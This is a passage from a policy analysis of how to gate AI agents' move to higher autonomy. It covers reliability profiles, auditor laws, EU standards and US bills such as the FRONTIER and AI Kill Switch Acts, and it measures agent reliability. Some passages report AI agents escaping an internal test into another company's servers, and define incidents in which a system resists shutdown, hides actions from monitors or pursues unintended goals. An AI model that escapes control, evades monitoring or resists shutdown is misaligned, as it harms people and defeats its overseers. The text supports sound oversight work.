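In the paper's notation, the scope of a deployment D is S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is the autonomy tier, O the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the control envelope. The Profile, P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}, adds the evidence (E), the minimum floors (F), the conditions under which the claim stays valid (V), and the identity of the issuer, the deployment and the method (I). Each part of the scope determines tests that the agent could fail. For example, if the company claims that the agent cannot alter permissions, an assessor can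 look for a credential that would let it do so.

To fill in the Profile, the company would have to decide which action class restoring an old setting belongs to, a question its internal gate could leave out. Hsu and colleagues order the classes mainly by how hard an action is to undo. Their eleventh class, labelled "irreversible and risk-amplifying", covers deploying to production and altering permissions. The company calls restoring an old setting reversible, but the change takes effect on a production server, so an assessor might put it in that class. Hsu and colleagues expect committees to spend time on boundary cases like this, but once a committee settled the point, every company with a similar agent would have the same answer.

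Floors are minimum conditions that work like the hard blocks in Bousetouane's readiness score. Hsu and colleagues require an example coding agent to attempt no catastrophic action during the test run, leave no tool in an unrecoverable state, and recognise the limits of its assignment at a rate above a mandatory threshold. If the payments company made "no lost payments" a floor, an agent that repaired 99 faults and lost a payment on the hundredth would fail.

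An agent can have a different level of assurance on each axis, from Level 1 (documents only) to Level 3 (independent tests), and the overall level is the lowest of the four:

L = min{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C}

If an assessor has verified the agent's permitted actions, autonomy and controls, but the company has only described the setting in which the agent works, the headline rating is Level 1. This prevents a company from paying for an audit of the easy part and advertising the result as a verdict on the whole agent.

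These levels don't let a buyer rank two agents, because each company tests in its own environment. To make ranking possible, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark, in which an independent assessor tests agents in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios. They expect this to be the most expensive and technically demanding part of the programme. Buyers could therefore compare what two agents are allowed to do long before they could compare how reliably the agents do it, so the argument from comparison holds only in part.

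A Profile also expires. In the paper's worked examples, each Profile lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. In another example, a bank's agent handles payment exceptions and may write internal notes but not move money. When the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent. The maintenance agent's Profile would also have to be suspended during retesting, so the company must have engineers ready to take over whenever the developer releases an update.

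Banks whose employees build thousands of agents could not afford a full audit of each one. Hsu and colleagues suggest a Profile for the shared platform, with the claim that no agent built there can exceed certain limits, whatever its creator intended. Individual agents can rely on that claim. If one agent exceeds the limits, the claim is false and every Profile that depends on it becomes void. This approach makes assurance cheaper, but a single mistake in the platform can undermine thousands of certificates.

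Hsu and colleagues write that the Profile records the controls an institution has chosen and tests whether they are real, but leaves the institution and its regulators to decide how much safety is enough. To turn the Profile into a gate, the partner bank would have to write a requirement into its contract, such as "no connection without Level 3 and a floor of no lost payments."

The design is also untested, so nobody yet knows whether it will meet its first success criterion, that two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Hsu and colleagues have not yet settled who qualifies as an independent assessor, and they leave fairness and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. Leaving out cybersecurity matters for an agent with credentials to payment servers, because an attacker who hijacks it could do far more damage than an accidental error would.

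### Regulatory markets

Standards bodies have their own legitimacy problem, which Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, call a "democratic deficit". Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and large firms can spare staff more easily than small firms or public-interest groups. Outsiders may even have trouble getting copies of the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by summer 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share copies. In 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have free access to standards that EU law cites as a way to show compliance.

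Hadfield and Clark think private bodies should not make some of these choices at all, even with better procedures. They contrast AI with steam boilers, for which the private Franklin Institute developed safety standards in 1836 after a series of deadly riverboat explosions. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could work out how to prevent it. But people disagree about what makes a hiring system fair, and courts and legislatures already have ways to settle such disputes.

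Like the boiler, the maintenance agent raises mostly technical questions. Nobody wants lost payments, and engineers are the right people to design a rollback test. How much risk merchants should bear so that the payments company can fix faults faster is a political choice, but it is a small part of the gate. The objection is much stronger for an agent that decides who gets a loan.

Hadfield and Clark would instead have the government set the outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy the services of one licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would devise the methods, which might include software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. They could also impose requirements or collect fines if the government authorised it. They would compete on cost and efficiency. A regulator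 that attracted customers by being lenient would miss the government's target and lose its licence.

This depends on the government noticing the miss. Officials can count fraudulent transactions every month, but if the outcome is a rare failure that halts payments nationwide, a lax regulator could keep its licence for years before anyone found out. The proposal also requires the government to compel companies to take part. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of such markets, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company work with at least one regulator before deploying an advanced system. It leaves open whether the regulators would be start-ups founded by former AI developers or existing institutions branching out.

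### How much of this California adopted

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must create procedures for suspending organizations that consider failings such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor documentation. It must also convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

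This resembles the licensing half of a regulatory market without the compulsory half. The law states that nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state also sets no outcome. The grounds for suspending an auditor concern its conduct and competence, and do not include harm later caused by the systems it audited. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier and more ambitious draft included both a state commission on AI standards and audits against an "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law contains neither.

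The law may still have some effect in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. An audit under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability. The payments company could show a judge that it had its maintenance agent audited, and the merchant suing it could argue that the audit missed the fault.

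The second law is stricter, but only for auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, starting in January 2029. A covered audit examines controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so the law might not cover a certificate that only a partner bank requires. Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job in the audited area during the previous year. They must list what they could not examine and keep their records for ten years. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

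The auditor must give its report to the company it audited, but the law does not require the company to publish it. A buyer comparing two agents would have to ask for both reports. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few are available for agents at present.

The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar point when it opposed an earlier draft of the bill. Its witness testified, according to Citizen Portal, that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage audits of inconsistent quality. A supporter answered that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison supports having auditors, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against, while California has begun to regulate who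 may audit AI systems before anyone has agreed on what the audits should check.

This order may be deliberate. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards audit requirements. If she is right, a later legislature could make audits compulsory with registered auditors already available to do them.

### Europe's late standards

The European Union is the best test so far of the claim that standards bodies move faster than lawmakers. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. European standards bodies write these at the request of the European Commission, which then publishes a reference to each accepted standard in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption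 of conformity"). A company can use another method, but then has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to begin writing standards in 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committees missed. They had to reach consensus among volunteers while the law was still changing. They also had to turn duties such as effective human oversight into requirements an assessor could check, and existing standards were of limited help. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, lets each business choose its own objectives, whereas the Act protects people outside the business. Hadfield and Clark observe that no operational standards yet define what makes AI unbiased, explainable, robust or subject to human oversight.

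Lawmakers then delayed the duties. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because companies did not yet have the standards they needed, and the committees were still working on them when the law was amended.

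Standards bodies can work faster under other conditions. Hadfield and Clark describe how China followed its 2023 rules for generative AI with a technical document the next year that sets pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But the Chinese government directs this process and has already made the political choices, and refusing a question is much easier to test than repairing a payment server. Hadfield and Clark add that nobody knows how the tests will affect the quality and cost of the systems.

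Supporters of standards reply that a late standard is a reason to use an interim one, which the AI Act already allows. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity until a harmonised standard replaces them. An interim specification for agents could require only three things, all of which companies already know how to do: name an owner, complete a successful rollback drill and prove that someone can stop the agent within a set time.

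Under interim rules, a company might build its tests around the temporary document and then have to rebuild them, and officials writing in a hurry may lack the expertise that made standards bodies attractive. Still, Europe's delay came from trying to settle technical and political questions in one set of documents. A standard for rollback drills can be written before people agree on what fairness means. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for the maintenance agent and much less so for systems that judge people.

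### The certificate for tier 3

Suppose a standard like the Agent Reliability Profile existed and the partner bank required it. The payments company would describe the maintenance agent on the four axes, and the standard would specify whether restoring a setting on a live server counts as reversible. An independent assessor would run the agent in a copy of the company's systems, feed it stale logs and conflicting instructions, cut its connection halfway through a change, and check that no payment disappeared. The assessor would also try to make the agent touch a second server.

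If one test was still failing in November, the assessor would not sign. The company could keep the agent at tier 2 through the shopping season, with an engineer approving each change, or promote it and lose the bank's connection. A certificate issued in October would lapse if the developer updated the underlying model in the first week of December, and the agent would return to tier 2 until the assessor had time to test it again.

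Without the clause in the bank's contract, or a similar demand from an insurer or regulator, the head of operations could read the assessor's report, disagree with it and promote the agent anyway.

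## The case for gates required by law

A statute could stop the head of operations from promoting the agent even if the payments company's board, bank and insurer had no objection. Supporters of legal gates think this matters most when a failure harms people who never agreed to the risk.

Suppose tier 3 would save the payments company $150,000 a year in engineers' time. Each year there is a 5% chance of a failure that costs the company $2 million and costs merchants and shoppers another $3 million. The company's expected loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, so promoting the agent pays. The expected loss to everyone is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000, so promoting the agent does more harm than good. In general, promotion pays the company when

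B > p × c

where B is the yearly saving, p the chance of failure and c the company's own cost. It benefits everyone together only when

B > p × (c + h)

where h is the harm to outsiders. When B falls between these two amounts, a company that calculates correctly in its own interest will still make a decision that is bad overall.

Lawsuits could fix this without a gate if they made the company pay for h. Two bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the operators and developers of agents that break into systems. But a victim has to find out whose agent caused the damage, and the company has to have enough money to pay. A firm with six engineers could go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone its agent harmed.

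Competition adds to the problem. If a rival moves its own agent to tier 3 and cuts its fees, the company that waits may lose merchants. A law that applies to both removes that disadvantage. Developers face a similar problem. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that AI development should slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Their agreement suggests that none finds it easy to slow down alone. However, large companies can also benefit from rules that newcomers can't afford to follow.

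Voluntary gates also tend to attract companies that are already careful. A deployer that has never tested a rollback is unlikely to sign a declaration promising to test one, and it can find a bank that doesn't ask for one. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made a related point about developers in a letter pressing for a vote on their own bill: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

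These are good reasons to have some law, but they don't settle what it should require. Existing laws and bills mostly make developers publish and follow a safety framework, have the government review a model before release, or let the authorities halt a model that is already in use.

### Laws that make developers publish a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Each developer chooses the risk thresholds in its own framework.

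New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are laws of the same kind. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included a real gate, which would have forbidden a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

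The most detailed design of this kind is a federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models above the same 10²⁶ threshold and adds duties as a developer grows:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report when releasing a new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
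| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, so the law would in effect require a gate for each model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the developer would still identify the thresholds. An auditor would then check each year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework.

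Such a law would make promises enforceable. For example, if OpenAI released a High-level model without the safeguards it has promised, the FRONTIER Act could cost it up to $1 million a day. However, OpenAI could change the commitment. The bill gives a developer 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons, so a company could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change later, provided the new framework still met the government's minimum.

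The licensed verifier has a harder job than the auditor, because it must judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill requires the framework to reduce risk enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a judgement about what society should accept, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The verifier reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate.

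The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to respond, but lists no penalty in this process for rejecting a recommendation. If the danger is imminent, the verifier must refer the case within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. Otherwise, the verifier relies mainly on publicity, since the developer must publish a redacted copy of each report. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

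The bill goes further than California's SB 813 in one respect. It requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has approved turn out to lack adequate risk reduction, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be their main penalty.

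### Laws that require a review before release

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a conventional gate. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon.

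The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. After that, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Under the voluntary federal review, a developer can decline to take part or can ignore what officials find.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, which is one of the main fears about licensing, but it makes how well the gate works depend on the agency's staffing. If five developers submit models in the same month and the agency can examine only three, two could reach the public without a completed review. A full 60-day review would take more than twice as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's public warning about Astra and the model's first release. Whether that is too long depends on what the agency finds, which nobody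 can know beforehand.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. As with the voluntary review, this argument is persuasive for weapons but much less so for a payment server.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would create a federal programme in the Department of Energy to assess and monitor AI systems. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to submit to testing, but the bill sets no score that a system must reach. Congress would later use the test results to decide what permanent oversight should require. Testing before setting a standard makes sense if nobody yet knows what a passing score should be, but until Congress acts, a developer could take part, get alarming results and still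 release the system.

Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published principles in October that would combine federal standards with continuous testing. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would write the standards, and both government and outside groups would run the tests. A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test whether agents help with weapons, while outside evaluators could test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The principles contain no bill text, and the aide said Congress would have to work out enforcement later.

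### Laws that let authorities halt a model

Other proposals let the developer decide whether to release a system but give the government a way to intervene afterwards. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Reps. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to maintain technical controls that can cut off particular users, stop a system from running and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order companies to use these controls after a "covered incident".

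Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases where, even without causing damage, a system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The company must obey an order at once, even if it appeals, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

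The order must be proportionate, which could mean slowing a system or disabling one ability instead of shutting it down. When writing the rules, the Secretary must also consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and ways to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. This matters to the payments company because if the government suspended the model behind the maintenance agent, the agent would stop wherever it was in a repair, and the company might learn about the order only when the developer notified its users.

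Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. The dates don't fit that very well, because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in. A better objection comes from Thierer, of R Street, who doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks they would be more likely to misuse it.

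The bill may not cover that break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and that it covers systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test of an unreleased model when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers, but Congress could settle the question by changing a few words. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of this problem because its emergency orders cover internal use.

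Anthropic's draft bill, which the company shared privately with members of Congress, would make intervention much harder. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

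| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When | After an incident | Before or during one | Before or during one |
| Level of harm | 10 deaths or $100 million; none for loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
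| Time limit or appeal | Reconsideration within five days, then a court | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; hearing and court review | The judge hears the case first |

A judge protects companies from an official who wants to punish a critic, a reasonable concern given the administration's dispute with Anthropic. But the judge needs evidence, which is hard to collect for a disaster that hasn't happened. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading developers has caused deaths or damage on this scale. The draft could still apply, since it concerns foreseeable risk, but the power is meant for harm far greater than any so far. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it benefits from a high threshold.

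### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need some Republican votes. President Trump, who can veto bills, has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

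The main dispute about the FRONTIER Act is whether it should override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, published in June as part of the Great American AI Act, would have blocked for three years any state laws on how developers build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its treatment of state laws made it harmful overall. A group of 203 state lawmakers also opposed the block.

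The version introduced in July was narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targeted laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. As of 1 December, she had not published the new text and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without him. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going further, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

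Industry groups want one national rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that most of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of three laws that apply to a handful of developers.

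Even so, a federal minimum would leave some of the uncertainty that companies dislike. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but allow more time to report an incident. To determine which law is more protective, someone would have to decide whether to compare them as a whole or one provision at a time.

The outcome makes little difference to the payments company. According to Trahan's summary of the July version, states could still regulate the use and deployment of AI by deployers and users, so a state could require a test before the maintenance agent reaches tier 3.

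Few states seem eager to do so. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered ordinary deployers that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Utah, a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

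### How the EU's AI Act reaches agents

The EU's AI Act covers agents, though it has no separate category for them, because its definition of an AI system includes software that acts with varying levels of autonomy. The Act applies to agents through both how a company uses them and the model they run on.

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, deciding whether a person can get credit, and serving as a safety component in certain kinds of critical infrastructure. Before anyone sells such a system or puts it into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

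The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is either a change not foreseen in the original assessment that affects whether the system complies, or a change to the system's intended purpose. Suppose an employer buys an agent that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to consider, and later lets it reject applicants by itself. That removes the human oversight that the assessment probably relied on, so the employer would take on the provider's duties and need a new assessment. This is a legal gate between two tiers that applies to an ordinary deployer. It will not take effect until 2 December 2027, because it was delayed after Europe's standards ran late.

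The maintenance agent probably falls outside it. The Act's infrastructure category covers critical digital infrastructure, such as data centres and the internet's address system, as well as road traffic and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The EU law that defines critical digital infrastructure lists banking separately. A safety component also has to protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, and an agent that restores server settings mostly keeps payments running. The same company would face much stricter rules for an agent that sorted job applications, even if a mistake by the maintenance agent could affect far more people. The Act's list is mainly meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and lost payments don't clearly fall under any of these.

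The duties on models apply regardless of use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The provider of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. These duties do not govern what permissions the payments company may give an agent built on that model.

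The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial law, comes closer. Since January 2025 it has required payment institutions to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, including changes to security settings. Giving the maintenance agent credentials to alter live servers would almost certainly count as such a change. The law applies because the company handles payments, and it would apply equally to changes unrelated to AI. It also lets the company decide what the agent must do to pass.

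Australia considered rules that would have reached more deployers. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings, including testing and human oversight. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

### Which laws would cover the maintenance agent

In this example, the payments company rents a model from a large developer, builds the maintenance agent on it and uses the agent only on its own servers.

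| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the main duties | Would it gate the move to tier 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Developers of the largest models | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Developers of the largest models | No |
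| American AI Security Act | In House committees | Developers of covered models | No, though it could delay the model's release |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sponsors are seeking a vote | Developers of advanced systems | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Companies that sell access to the largest systems | No, though an order could stop the agent |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | The largest developers | No, though a court order could stop the agent |
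| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | NIST, which would write guidance for organisations that use agents | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Model providers | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | In force | Financial companies | Yes, if the company operates in the EU, but it writes its own test |

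The American frontier laws don't cover the agent, mainly because of how they define deployment. Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. When the payments company moves its agent to tier 3, it makes nothing available to anyone outside the company. Even if it had fine-tuned a very large open-weight model, and so arguably counted as a frontier developer, using that model on its own servers would not be deployment under the bill.

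The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system that "incorporates" a covered technology only if they also offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The payments company wouldn't meet the revenue requirement, because it earns its money from payments. But the bill requires the Secretary to update these definitions every year, so a future administration could try to include more deployers without returning to Congress.

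The Stop Rogue AI Act is the only one of these American bills written for organisations that use agents. WLRN reports that NIST would develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding whether their actions fall within accepted uses. Crowell & Moring describe these as standards for the secure use of agents, with several layers of protection. The payments company could use the guidance to write its gate, but would be required to follow it only if Congress added a duty and a penalty, or a regulator adopted the guidance.

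Lawmakers had some reason to begin with developers, because there are few of them and a dangerous ability in one model can reach thousands of deployers. A rule for every deployer would affect millions of decisions, most of them about agents that summarise documents or schedule meetings. But a developer's auditor would have no reason to examine the permissions that a customer gives its agent, and no authority at the customer's company to do so.

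A law could close this gap without covering every agent. It could apply only when an agent gains the power to change a system whose failure would harm many people outside the company. It could then require a rollback drill, a tested way to stop the agent and a named responsible person. The company could keep the evidence and show it to an inspector on request, so officials would not have to give approval each time an agent gains this power. Such a law would resemble Europe's financial rule but would specify part of the test.

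### Small firms, ageing rules and moving abroad

Small firms can struggle with compliance because much of the cost is fixed. A $50,000 audit may be trivial for a bank but unaffordable for a start-up. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it exempts small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes a statement that the bill avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" by tying its coverage to large investments in AI.

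This reply works for the bill as written but not for a law that covered the payments company. The size thresholds that spare small firms also leave most deployers outside the law. A small company can run an agent that does a lot of damage, so a deployer law would have to exempt low-risk uses instead of low-revenue companies. It could reduce the cost by accepting a shared test of a common platform, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks that run thousands of agents.

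Thierer told Reason that a legal minimum can become a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the rule and stop competing to do better. This could happen, particularly if passing the legal test protects a company in court. But the rule matters most for companies that would otherwise do less than the minimum, such as a careless payments company that would have to run its first rollback drill. Whether this gain is larger than the loss from careful companies, which might relax a little, depends on how many careless companies there are and how good the legal test is.

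Rules can also go out of date, so Fathom proposes that the law set the goal and leave the methods to licensed verifiers, who can improve their tests without waiting for Congress. The FRONTIER Act does this, and its Under Secretary must review the requirements for frameworks every year. The bill is less flexible about whom it covers, because the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but can't lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models will fall outside the law until Congress amends it. A threshold based on what an agent can do to other people's systems would go out of date more slowly, because an administrator's password gives the same access whichever model uses it.

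The remaining worry is that strict rules will drive AI work abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering "American innovation", and Reason says the United States held back commercial drones with years of approvals and paperwork. In a post dismissing calls for regulation, Trump complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too difficult. His complaint was about construction, however, and Finland is subject to the EU's AI Act.

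A company that moves abroad can escape rules on training models more easily than rules on selling them. If a developer trains a model in another country and keeps it for its own use there, American officials may have little power over it. A law can still apply when the developer sells the model to American customers. The EU's AI Act already covers systems on the European market wherever their makers are based. A developer might respond by withholding a model from that market, leaving customers there without a useful product.

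A rule about deployment is harder to escape. The payments company could move its engineers and servers to another country, but it would still process payments for merchants at home, under a licence that depends on the regulators there.

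## Whether readiness can be measured well enough to enforce

A law can fairly penalise the payments company for promoting an agent that failed a test only if two competent assessors would usually agree that the agent failed. A rollback drill nearly meets this standard, because the old setting either returns within the time limit or doesn't. Reliability is harder to judge, because an agent can repair a fault one day and fail to repair an identical one the next.

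### Four dimensions of reliability

Most benchmarks run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it completed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this average leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. Suppose two maintenance agents each repair 90% of faults. If one always fails on database faults, the company can keep it away from databases, but no such restriction will help if the other fails at random.

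They take four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering and divide them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent behaves the same way each time | Run each task five times and compare the outcomes, actions and costs |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with changed conditions | Make tools fail, rename or reorder data fields, and reword instructions, then compare its accuracy with normal runs |
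| Predictability | Whether its confidence matches its results | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task, then check whether it succeeded |
| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly | Have a language model read the record of each run and grade any violations |

The formulas show why a single score would make a poor gate. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a proportion p of its runs, outcome consistency is

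(2p − 1)²

One metric scores how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs, and is meant to be separate from accuracy. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a gate that used this metric would need a minimum success rate as well.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 8% of runs therefore gets the same score, 0.98, as one that commits serious violations in 2%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit, because averaging can hide rare disasters.

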